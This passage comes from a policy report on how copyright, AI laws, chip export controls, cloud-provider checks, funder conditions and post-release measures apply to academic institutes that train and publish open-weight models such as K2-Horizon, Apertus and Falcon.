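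The government controls these institutes in other ways. It funds TII directly, and Abu Dhabi has a council whose responsibilities include regulating AI research in the emirate, according to White & Case. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs the council, also chairs G42, MBZUAI's partner on K2 Think. The council could probably stop a release with an informal request, but Sheikh Tahnoon has commercial and political reasons to want releases to go ahead.

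General laws still apply, though with gaps. The UAE's data protection law excludes government bodies. Its copyright law has no specific exception for text and data mining, so copying protected works to train a model in Abu Dhabi could be unlawful, but a newspaper that sued a state institute over it would probably have little chance of success.

Switzerland has no general AI law either. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to change particular laws where necessary. It decided against copying the EU's approach. It asked officials to draft the legal changes by the end of 2026. The convention largely excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, so it is unlikely to add duties during a training run.

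Apertus's developers are subject to ordinary Swiss law, and independent courts can enforce it against them. The data protection act applies to personal information in the training data. Since 2020, Swiss copyright law has allowed copying for scientific research if the researcher has lawful access to the work and the copying is part of a technical process. The Apertus team went beyond these conditions by leaving out websites whose owners had objected.

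### Why copyright rules on training stop at borders

Copyright is one of the few areas of law that apply directly to training at any scale. A developer normally has to copy books, articles or pictures onto its own computers before training on them, and copyright owners have the right to control copying.

International treaties oblige countries to protect foreign authors, but copyright is territorial, so a photographer has a separate right in each country, even in the same picture. Whether training is lawful therefore depends on where the computers are. A photographer who found her work in K2-Horizon's published data would not know which country's law to rely on, because IFM hasn't disclosed where its cluster is.

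Japan and Singapore have chosen permissive rules. Article 30-4 of Japan's copyright act lets anyone use a work for data analysis or other purposes that don't involve enjoying what the work expresses. The article covers companies as well as universities, and copyright owners can't opt out with a notice on a website. The main limit is that the use must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. For example, a developer might break the law by copying a database that its owner sells specifically for data analysis.

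Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 also permits copying for computational data analysis, including by companies, and a contract can't take this right away. The developer must have lawful access to the works, so it may not bypass a paywall. It may share the copies only so that others can check its results or work with it on related research. An institute in Singapore could therefore train a model on copyrighted articles and publish the weights, but it would have trouble publishing the articles as part of an open dataset.

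Neither Japan nor Singapore has a strict AI law. Japan passed an AI act in 2025 that promotes research and contains no fines, and Singapore relies mainly on voluntary frameworks. An institute that could choose where to train its models would find few obstacles in either country.

US copyright law has no specific exception for AI training, so courts apply the general defence of fair use. One factor is whether the use was commercial or for non-profit education, which should help universities. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright. Ross had used material from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search service. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court expressly distinguished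 this from a generative AI case. An institute that gives away a general-purpose model would have a better defence than Ross had, but it could still lose.

The UK has its own academic exception, which lets researchers copy works for data analysis if they have lawful access and their only purpose is non-commercial research. A company can't use it, and a university that released its model for commercial use might not qualify either.

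### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

British courts have examined the problem of cross-border training in most detail, in a dispute about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. According to the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the model grew out of research by a group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and colleagues at Heidelberg. The group had published the weights of its own models by April 2022. Stability AI, an English company, then gave two of the researchers access to a cluster of Amazon computers outside the UK. In August 2022 the first public versions of Stable Diffusion appeared on the group's own GitHub and Hugging Face pages.

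Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability in London in January 2023, alleging that Stability had taken millions of Getty's pictures to train the model. Stability admitted that the training data included at least some of them, so the claim was promising on the facts.

Getty abandoned its claim about training shortly before closing submissions because it had no evidence that any training took place in the UK. The court therefore never decided whether training on copyrighted pictures without permission is lawful. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that developers can avoid British copyright law by training abroad.

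Getty tried to get round this problem with its remaining copyright claim. British law also restricts importing an "infringing copy", which includes an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The rule was originally useful against goods such as pirated books. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were such an article because the developer had copied photographs to make them.

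In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article could be something intangible, like a file of weights, but held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. She contrasted the weights with a memory chip in an earlier case, which was an infringing copy only while it briefly held part of a pirated video game. Training on the photographs had changed the weights, but they "have never contained or stored an infringing copy", so she rejected Getty's claim.

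The ruling may not protect every model. Getty had conceded that Stable Diffusion didn't store its pictures, but a claimant who could show that a model had memorised a text might not concede this. A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI on this point, finding that its models' weights contained song lyrics that the models could reproduce. Language models are more prone to memorisation than image models, or at least it is easier to demonstrate in them, so the makers of Apertus or K2-Horizon shouldn't rely too heavily on the British decision.

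Mrs Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. The appeal concerns the weights and can't revive the abandoned training claim. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that she considered the point "both novel and important", since no British court had ruled on it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that Getty was about to argue the point in the Court of Appeal.

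A win for Getty would affect open-weight developers most. The judge also decided what counted as importing, in case her reading of the law was wrong. She found that every download of the weights to a UK computer was an import, and that there may have been millions. But people who used Stable Diffusion through a website on foreign servers imported nothing, because the weights never left those servers. Taylor Wessing (2026) therefore expects that models hosted abroad would remain lawful even if Getty won, which would give Stability a way round the ruling.

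An institute could use that workaround only if it didn't publish its weights. British copyright would then restrict K2-Horizon but not a closed model trained on the same articles. A fully open developer would also be the easiest to sue. The claimant has to show that the developer knew, or had reason to believe, that it was dealing in infringing copies, and anyone can search the pre-training data that IFM has published.

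### K2-Horizon in ten places

The table assumes that IFM trained K2-Horizon outside the place each row covers, except in the UAE row. Copyright law would also apply wherever the training actually took place.

| Place | What triggers a duty | Academic exemption | IFM's duties for K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Placing a general-purpose model on the market | Models solely for research | Copyright policy and data summary |
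| California | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | None | None |
| New York, from 2027 | As California, with a link to New York | New York universities and Empire AI | None |
| US, federal | No general law on training | None needed | None |
| China | A generative AI service for the mainland public | Anyone not serving that public | None, unless IFM offers a service there |
| UAE | General law only | Government bodies, for data protection | No AI-specific duties |
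| Switzerland | General law only | Copying for research | None |
| Japan | Copying in Japan | None needed; anyone may copy for analysis | None |
| Singapore | Copying in Singapore | None needed; anyone may copy for analysis | None |
| UK | Copying in the UK, or importing an infringing copy | Copying for non-commercial research | None, unless Getty wins its appeal |

### Do academic exemptions create a gap?

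At present, academic exemptions do almost nothing to let universities publish dangerous models without the tests that a company would have to do, although this is a common worry. If New York removed its exemption, IFM would still have no duties there, because K2-Horizon's training compute is far below 10^26 FLOP. A company that published an identical model would have no duties either. China's exclusion also covers companies. The thresholds and definitions in the rules leave a gap for capable open-weight models, which benefits other developers as well as universities.

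The New York exemption could matter later. At the efficiency the Apertus team achieved, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 89 million GPU-hours and, at a rough guess of $2 per hour, cost nearly $180 million. Hardly any university could pay that alone. Empire AI has several hundred million dollars in public and private funding, though it has to share its computers among many research projects. It would have no duties under the Act if it did such a run.

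A company might also have a university train its model to avoid the rules. The roles of companies and universities can easily mix. For Stable Diffusion, a company supplied the computers, while university researchers trained the model and published the first versions. The RAISE Act partly deals with this by covering anyone who "initiated the training" of a frontier model. A company that planned a training run and hired a New York university to carry it out would probably still be covered. But if a professor proposed the project and the company only donated computing time, the university would be the developer and the exemption might apply.

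Supporters can argue that exemptions protect valuable research at very little risk. A company can spread the fixed costs of compliance, such as lawyers and outside testers, over millions of customers, but a laboratory of twenty people can't. Independent scientists also need open models with published data to study how training affects behaviour, including dangerous behaviour. And because institutes are behind the frontier, somebody who wants help with a cyberattack has little reason to choose K2-Horizon when GLM-5.2 is stronger and also free.

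That last argument is convincing for now, but it depends on companies still publishing stronger models. Most of the best open-weight models come from China, and Webster thinks Beijing could still decide to restrict them. If it did, an institute in Abu Dhabi or Zurich might be publishing the most capable open weights in the world, even if its models were no larger than before.

Protecting research is also much easier to justify for training than for publication. Scientists can study a model inside a university without giving it to everyone, and they can usually reverse a mistake made at that stage. A legislature could exempt all academic training runs and still require a university to test a sufficiently capable model before uploading the weights. New York's exemption depends on whether the university is engaged in academic research, which gives courts some room to distinguish training from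 publication, but the legislature could have made the distinction clearer.

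## Inspecting or stopping a training run through chips, cloud providers and funders

A law requiring a university to test its model before uploading the weights would only work if someone could block the upload. Several parties can do this during training, when the unfinished weights are on a known set of disks and the run depends on a chip supplier, a data centre operator and a funder. Once the weights are on Hugging Face, none of these suppliers can undo the release by withdrawing.

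Stopping a run for an inspection would do the developer fairly little harm. *K2-Horizon* reports that IFM's software saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps of the flagship's 450,000-step pre-training run, and that the team treated automatic restarts as routine. During one bad stretch, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times. Pausing it for an inspection would have left expensive chips idle but lost at most about 250 steps of work. Inspectors would have less time to test a nearly finished model, since the flagship's last stages, which taught it to carry out tasks, took 13.3 days.

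An organization may be able to stop a training run without having the legal power to do so. Among chips, cloud services and funding, only chip exports have a working licensing system, which the United States built to keep hardware from its rivals, not to make models safer.

### American chip licences and the UAE

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who may receive advanced American AI chips. A supplier shipping them to a restricted destination applies for a licence, naming the buyer and the users. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions such as security measures and regular reports. If the buyer breaks the conditions, BIS can't easily get the chips back, but it can block the next shipment, which matters to an institute that plans to train another model.

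France and Switzerland are outside these restrictions, so BIS has no comparable control over the machines that trained BLOOM and Apertus. Exports of H200 chips to the UAE, however, needed a US licence until July 2026, so if IFM's undisclosed cluster is in Abu Dhabi, an American official probably approved the shipment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips for G42, IFM's partner on K2 Think, subject to security and reporting requirements.

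The US relaxed these controls in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists who in the UAE can now receive advanced chips without a licence: government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, with their subsidiaries. Everyone else still needs a licence or must ask BIS to add them to the list, and the Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide.

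The rule names neither TII nor MBZUAI. TII is part of the Abu Dhabi government, so it could argue that it qualifies for the exemption for government agencies. MBZUAI would find that harder to argue, because the exemption expressly excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees, and a state-backed university closely resembles a grantee. MBZUAI would probably need a licence to buy its own chips.

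A university could rent the chips instead. The rule requires the approved list to cover "all end users", but BIS has traditionally treated renting out computing power as a service, not as an export of the chips. A licensing officer might therefore never review a university that used Core42's machines through a cloud account.

The US government still has some influence over Core42. Core42's and G42's approvals expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and the two firms will have to apply again if they haven't become American companies by then. American officials could then ask for something new, such as a test for dangerous capabilities before any customer publishes a model trained on the machines. They haven't done so yet, and the July rule controls who uses the chips but doesn't limit the size of the models or the publication of their weights. Asking would also strain relations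 with the UAE, which is praised in the same document as a military partner and a source of over $1 trillion of investment in the United States.

### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The US took a much harsher measure against one research institute in March 2025, when BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the non-profit that made WuDao, to its Entity List. Suppliers anywhere in the world then needed a licence to send BAAI items covered by American export rules. BIS said it listed BAAI for supporting China's military modernisation, an accusation BAAI disputed.

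BAAI continued to publish models. In June 2025 it released RoboBrain 2.0, a set of open-weight models for controlling robots, and in October it released Emu3.5, a model that handles text, pictures and video. Emu3.5 has about 34 billion parameters, and BAAI trained it on more than 10 trillion tokens. The training took at least 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as the pre-training of K2-Horizon's flagship.

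Nobody outside BAAI knows how large its models would have been without the listing, so the listing's full effect can't be measured. A listing stops new deliveries, but an institute can still use the chips it already has and any it can buy from Chinese makers such as Huawei. A listing also doesn't cover openly published software, so BAAI could keep using American open-source tools, and it still uploads its weights to Hugging Face. The listing may have made BAAI's next training run more expensive, but it didn't stop BAAI from training large models or giving them away.

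Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* makes the same point about China as a whole, arguing that export controls buy time but can't determine who leads. It reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. Download counts measure popularity more than danger, but they show that chip controls have done little to slow the spread of Chinese weights.

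American policy on selling chips to China has become uneven. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register introduced case-by-case review for shipping H200-class chips to China. Applicants must certify, among other things, that American customers won't have to wait longer as a result. The rule kept a presumption of refusal for organisations based in China that want the chips in another country. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for those buyers. A Chinese institute might therefore have a better chance of getting an H200 in Beijing than in Kuala Lumpur, unless, like BAAI, it is on the Entity List.

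### Cloud providers and the Falcon test

A cloud company knows more about a training run than any regulator does. Ansari points out that providers already record the number and type of chips, hours of use, network traffic and power draw for billing. Software can also use such records to estimate whether a job is AI training. In one set of tests, it was right 95% of the time across ten model designs, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work.

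Under proposals for customer checks, a cloud provider would first verify who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the computers for. The provider would then count the customer's chip-hours, without looking at its data or code, and raise a warning as the total approached a legal threshold. If the total passed the threshold, the provider would report to the government, which could order it to suspend the account. Ansari summarises Heim and others' argument that providers could in this way act as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers for the state.

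The US came close to such a system. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under which American cloud companies would have to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal also covered foreign firms that resell American cloud services. In January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, President Trump rescinded the Biden executive order behind the reporting duty, and the rule never took effect. Ansari says the order imposed identity checks, but it only told the department to propose them.

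Falcon is a good test of what the rule would have achieved. At 50% utilisation, training Falcon-180B would have taken nearly ten weeks on the 4,096 chips that TII rented from Amazon. Amazon knew its customer's name and could hardly have missed an order that large. It could also have cut TII off at any time, wherever the data centre was, whereas American chip controls did not generally cover the UAE when the training began.

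Yet Amazon would probably not have had to report the run. The proposal did not yet define a reportable model, and the executive order's interim threshold was 10^26 FLOP. Falcon-180B used about 4% of that. Even with a report, American officials would have learned only that an institute of a friendly government was training a language model, which TII announced publicly anyway. To stop the run, they would have needed a reason to use sanctions or emergency powers.

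A narrower form of customer check did become law in November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips bound for an overseas data centre if the centre supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round the limits on physical shipments by renting machines in third countries.

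Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 comes to about 989 × 16, or 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 H200s for all such customers of a data centre combined. Centres that were already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The law firm also considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge, so the courts may have to settle some of these questions.

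If TII trained Falcon on Amazon's machines today, the November rule would not affect it, because the UAE is not on the embargo list. The 2026 rule covers data centres worldwide but far fewer customers than the 2024 proposal, which would have covered every foreign customer of an American cloud company. It is uncertain whether the rule covers research institutes such as BAAI, which is a non-profit, because the rule's summary refers to "companies", whereas BIS's guidance in May used the broader word "entities".

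### Public supercomputers and grant conditions

Universities often can't afford a commercial cloud for their largest training runs, so they apply for time on a public supercomputer. Applicants describe the model, the data and the purpose to a committee, which can ask questions before training starts and decides whether the project deserves the hours. The centre's staff give each approved project an account with a fixed allowance. They also run the software that schedules jobs, so they can cancel one at any moment, which gives them more direct control than any export office or cloud regulator has.

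BLOOM's funders set conditions that encouraged publication. GENCI, the French computing agency, gives researchers free time on its machines for open research, on condition that they publish their results and acknowledge the support. To train BLOOM, BigScience received time that it valued at about €3 million and used 384 A100 chips for three and a half months. BLOOM's licence forbids some harmful uses, but BigScience's members wrote those terms, not the funders.

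Apertus came out of the Swiss AI Initiative, which EPFL and ETH Zurich began in late 2023. The initiative was promised 10 million GPU-hours on Alps at the start and, later, CHF 20 million from the body that funds the federal universities. Neither Apertus's documentation nor BLOOM's mentions a requirement that the team test for dangerous abilities or that the computing centre approve the weights before release. The Swiss initiative's stated purpose was to build open and transparent models, so a funder that tried to delay publication would have been acting against its own programme.

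Funders have intervened more forcefully in other fields. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, but it only asked privately funded laboratories to stop. It lifted the pause in December 2017. The EU's Horizon Europe programme requires applicants to complete an ethics self-assessment, which includes questions about AI, before they receive a grant. A computing agency could adapt either idea fairly cheaply. For example, it could withhold the last tenth of a project's computing hours until outside testers had examined an intermediate checkpoint.

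Reviewers are a weak point in this plan. A committee that is good at judging physics simulations may know little about cyberattacks, and scientists have reason to fear that politicians would use a safety condition to block research they dislike. Those problems seem manageable for the few projects a year that are large enough to matter.

A bigger difficulty is that grant conditions would bind the institutes that are already easiest to deal with. They could apply to the teams behind BLOOM and Apertus, and to Ai2, the Seattle non-profit that develops OLMo and won a $75 million award from the US National Science Foundation in 2025. The main funder of Falcon and K2-Horizon is Abu Dhabi's government, which wants the models released. It could set conditions more easily than anyone else, but a foreign regulator would first have to persuade it to.

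### Would the cluster stand out?

Suppose an institute plans a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about what the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model needed. At its top speed, an H200 does about 8.5 × 10^19 operations a day. The run therefore takes some 46,800 GPU-days at full speed, and more in practice:

GPUs needed = 46,800 ÷ (utilisation × days)

| Utilisation | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
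| 50% (the European Commission's example) | 3,100 | 1,000 | 520 |
| 32% (as for Apertus) | 4,900 | 1,600 | 810 |
| 10% (as estimated for Jais 3's flagship) | 15,600 | 5,200 | 2,600 |

A reasonable central estimate is 1,600 GPUs (200 servers of the kind IFM used) for three months. Renting them would cost about $7 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and buying them would cost nearly $50 million at $30,000 each.

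Sellers and operators would notice a run this size. Cloud companies get few orders from universities for 1,600 linked GPUs, and a licensing officer would see the same number on an application. The run would use roughly 15% of Alps, which has a little over 10,000 GPUs, for a whole season.

The cluster would be hard to identify from outside. According to *K2-Horizon*, each H200 is rated at 700 watts, so the chips would draw 1.1 megawatts, and the whole installation perhaps 2 or 3 with cooling and the rest of the servers. This is much more than BLOOM's average of 0.15 megawatts (3,600 kilowatt-hours a day), but only about 1% of the 200-megawatt first stage of the data-centre campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. Infrared images might reveal the campus, but not which of its tenants was training a model. Ansari adds that climate simulations and other heavy computing can look similar on a power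 meter, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for such monitoring. Other users' jobs on the same machines, as in IFM's case, would make training even harder to detect.

Biden's executive order required reports on clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H200s. The example's 1,600 H200s are only 1.6% of that, but about twice the November 2026 limit of 760. However, 750 H200s could complete the same run in around 195 days at 32% utilisation, so an institute covered by the November 2026 rule could stay below the limit by training for longer.

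Smuggling could keep even the sellers from knowing where their chips end up. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million of H100s and H200s in about eight months, before American prosecutors broke it up in 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that is over 5,000 GPUs, three times the number needed in the example. This is some evidence that strict controls push activity out of sight, although the authorities did catch this network. An institute that wants credit for its model also has less to gain from hiding than a company under sanctions.

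Developers can also spread a run over several sites, so that no single cluster looks large. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. This makes a rule based on the size of one building less useful, and makes software that recognises training from its traffic less accurate. Providers would also need to share customer checks, since each would see only a fraction of the total. The November rule partly addresses this by counting data centres as one if they are networked to share work. Institutes could distribute runs for innocent reasons, because a collaboration like BigScience might have computing time from five countries and no single committee that sees the whole project.

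### Checking what a run is doing

After finding a cluster, an inspector still has to check whether the developer is obeying the rules on training. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights it was working on and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if the weights change at all. The developer would keep a record of the training, including the data and settings. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a sample of chips and check that the recorded training produces weights that match them. Governments would also have to track who owns the chips, because otherwise a developer could do the forbidden run on machines it hadn't declared.

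The inspectors wouldn't need to take the model away. Shavit suggested that both sides agree on a neutral computing cluster for the checks, because purely mathematical proofs would take far too much computation. He left the central part, a secure and efficient way to prove that a training record is genuine, to future research.

K2-Horizon shows roughly how much computation a check would take. IFM usually kept a long-term checkpoint every 5,000 steps. Repeating 5,000 steps of the flagship's training takes about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly more than training Pythia-12B took in total. An inspector who had the 250-step checkpoints could repeat a stretch with a twentieth of that computation, but IFM deleted most of them to save space. The inspector would also need the training software's internal state, which affects how far each weight moves, and would have to tolerate small differences in the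 results, because large clusters don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. An institute that publishes its data, code and checkpoints supplies much of the record Shavit wanted, but only after the run is over.

In April 2026 Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that the ones in use are mostly administrative: billing records, export controls, account suspensions and physical inspections. Inspectors can already enter a data centre with permission, and rough power monitoring is also available.

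Checking a chip's location could become possible fairly soon. Servers at known places would send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove that the chip is nearby. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. A regulator with access to the network could find out which country K2-Horizon's successor was being trained in.

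The more ambitious mechanisms remain undeveloped:

- Meters on the chip that count operations and resist tampering. The H100 has counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and the owner can reach them through the chip's basic software.
- Proof of training on the lines Shavit proposed.
- Secure hardware that can vouch for a run across thousands of chips. Ansari found that existing versions did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs.
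- Off-switches that disable a chip unless an authority keeps renewing its permission.
- Joint control, in which several governments must sign before a large run can start. No prototype exists, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative.

Some of these measures would meet political resistance even if engineers got them to work. Few governments would spend billions on a national data centre that the US government could switch off, and the UAE and Switzerland are both training models partly to depend less on foreigners. Splitting the authority between several countries might help, but nobody has worked out how they would make decisions together.

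On-chip metering would also take years to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. If they had started when the assessment came out, the meters would be common sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Until then, a government that wants to know what an institute is training will mostly have to ask the institute, its funder or the company that runs its computers.

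## Acting after the weights have been published

If an institute doesn't answer, or gives a misleading answer, a regulator may discover a problem only once the weights are on Hugging Face. Somebody with a one-gigabit connection can download the largest K2-Horizon model in under two hours, so even a takedown order the day after release would be late. The developer can delete its own page, but it doesn't know who else has a copy and can't switch those copies off. People who have the weights can also remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further.

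A regulator can still punish the developer, limit how people use the model, or try to take it out of circulation. Most of the available tools serve only one of these aims.

| Tool | Whom it binds | Punishes the developer? | Limits use? | Removes the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removal | The hosting platform | Slightly | Slightly | Only that copy |
| Duties on deployers | Companies that use the model | No | Yes, among law-abiding companies | No |
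| Procurement ban | Government agencies and their suppliers | Slightly | Only in government work | No |
| Sanctions | Anyone who deals with the institute | Yes | Slightly | No |
| Export controls on weights | Whoever sends weights abroad | No | Only before publication | No |
| Download ban | Everyone in one country | Slightly | Partly | No |

### Removal from hosting platforms

Taking down a model's page is the quickest response, and it has a mixed record. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a version of EleutherAI's GPT-J that a researcher had fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. People had already downloaded it more than a thousand times. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, someone leaked them as a torrent, which lets users download a file from one another instead of from a central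 server. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the torrent kept working.

Taking down training data does not affect models already trained on it. The Pile, which was used to train Pythia, included nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group persuaded the main host to remove the books, and Hugging Face disabled its copy, but the Pythia and Dolly models stayed online.

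A takedown still causes some inconvenience. Many programs fetch a model from Hugging Face by name, so they would stop working until someone changed the address, and cautious companies would look for another model. But an American or European order has no force over a Chinese platform such as OpenI, and people can upload the weights again under a new name. A platform can automatically block exact copies of the original files, but users routinely round the weights to save space, which produces files that don't match.

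### Duties on companies that deploy the model

A regulator can't find everyone who has a copy of a model, but it can find most of the companies in its own country that use one. This suits the approach of Wang and colleagues, who would regulate uses of AI instead of models. Laws on lending, hiring and housing already apply to companies that use AI for those decisions, wherever the developer trained it. A regulator could also require these companies to check a model's origin, or to stop using any model on an official list.

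Acting after publication is easier with the largest models because of their size. Running K2-Horizon's flagship at full precision takes a server with eight H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $16 an hour. Almost any business could afford that, but it would probably rent the server from a cloud company, which would know who the customer was. The 7-billion-parameter version runs on a good laptop, without a cloud company.

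Duties on deployers mainly affect people who would obey the law anyway. They are a good way to address unfair loan decisions, because a bank will file an assessment, but they do little against cyberattacks, because criminals won't file one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility is also hard to assign when one organisation trains a model, another modifies it and a third builds it into a product.

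### Procurement bans

Governments can also refuse to use a model. In February 2025 Australia banned "DeepSeek products, applications and web services" from federal government devices because it was worried about the security of official data. A ban like this is quick and doesn't need the developer's cooperation. It can influence private companies too, since they may not want to use one model for government contracts and another for everyone else.

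It is difficult to decide which models to ban. Later that month the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. It is unclear whether an American derivative like this is still a DeepSeek product. It is also unclear whether a ban on Chinese models would cover K2 Think, which comes from a university in Abu Dhabi, because IFM built the first version from one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

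### Sanctions on the institute

Sanctions are the harshest way to punish a developer. The US Treasury can freeze an organisation's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. If it did this to MBZUAI, the university would lose its laboratory in Sunnyvale, its online service on Amazon's cloud and its partnership with Cerebras, but K2-Horizon's weights would still work. The UAE's close relations with Washington make such sanctions very unlikely.

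In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a freely available program that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. GitHub, a site for sharing code, removed the project, and a professor at Johns Hopkins University put the code back online for teaching and research. The Treasury then clarified that Americans could lawfully copy and discuss the code. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because parts of the program ran automatically and nobody could own or control them. A court might find the comparison with published weights persuasive, although a developer can own the copyright in weights it can't recall.

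American law also limits sanctions on information. The Berman Amendment, a 1988 law, bars the president from using emergency economic powers to block trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. Courts relied on it in 2020 when they stopped President Trump from banning TikTok. It is unclear whether a file of weights counts as informational material.

### The 2025 control on model weights

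The United States has tried once to control the export of model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, with an exception for organisations based in 18 close allies. Companies had until 15 May to comply. The Bureau reasoned that thieves can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere immediately.

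According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the control covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and BIS believed that none yet existed. It also covered weights that a foreign developer had trained on chips subject to American export rules. An institute in Abu Dhabi could therefore have needed an American licence to send its own model to a partner in Zurich, if the model met the compute threshold and the institute kept the weights private.

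BIS exempted published weights, which it said was its general practice. It cited a July 2024 report from another part of the Commerce Department, which had found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models. Tech Policy Press gives a more practical reason: nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication.

Two further exemptions followed from this one. A closed model was exempt if its developer had trained it with less computation than the largest published model, since a rival could download the published one. A company could also build a closed model on published weights and export it freely, provided the extra training stayed below 10^25 operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher. As open-weight models grew, the control would have covered fewer closed models.

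BIS would normally have refused a licence to send such weights to Switzerland, the UAE and other countries outside the group of allies. An American company would therefore probably have been unable to share a model privately with ETH Zurich, but the exemption would have allowed it to publish the same weights on Hugging Face without a licence.

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, part of the American export regulations, software is published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". K2-Horizon's licence easily meets that test. A release only to approved researchers, as Meta first tried with LLaMA, would probably fail it. The rule therefore favoured developers who released everything over those who were more careful.

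The control never had any practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticizes the rule for its "burdensome new regulatory requirements" and for offending dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. It also promises a formal repeal and a replacement.

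The announcement called this a rescission. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the office that audits the government for Congress, concluded that the rule remained in effect and that Commerce had only stopped enforcing it. GAO added that Commerce's decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

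The repeal finally came in the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) describes it as reversing the earlier rule, and Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, calls it a formal repeal. This presumably ended the control on weights too. BIS has kept tightening its controls on hardware. According to Morrison Foerster, the same rule introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

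### Where export controls could still work

Export controls can be very effective when one company controls all access to a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

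The legal basis was doubtful. The Harvard Law Review blog describes a secret letter, sent without warning, and asks whether a company has exported anything when a foreigner types a question and gets a reply. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) considers it novel to treat access as an export. It also considers it novel to control a model itself, because the 2025 rule had covered only weights. The government later removed the controls, according to NCUSCR, an American group that works on relations with China.

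The same letter would have achieved very little against K2-Horizon. IFM could have shut down its online service, but people who had downloaded the weights would have kept using them. Khawam argues that export controls on open-weight models can still work, but only at "the right chokepoints", since developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

For an institute, the most useful of these is probably the supply of chips, because it comes before the training run. Just Security argues that controls on chipmaking equipment, which apply a step earlier, still impose real costs and delays.

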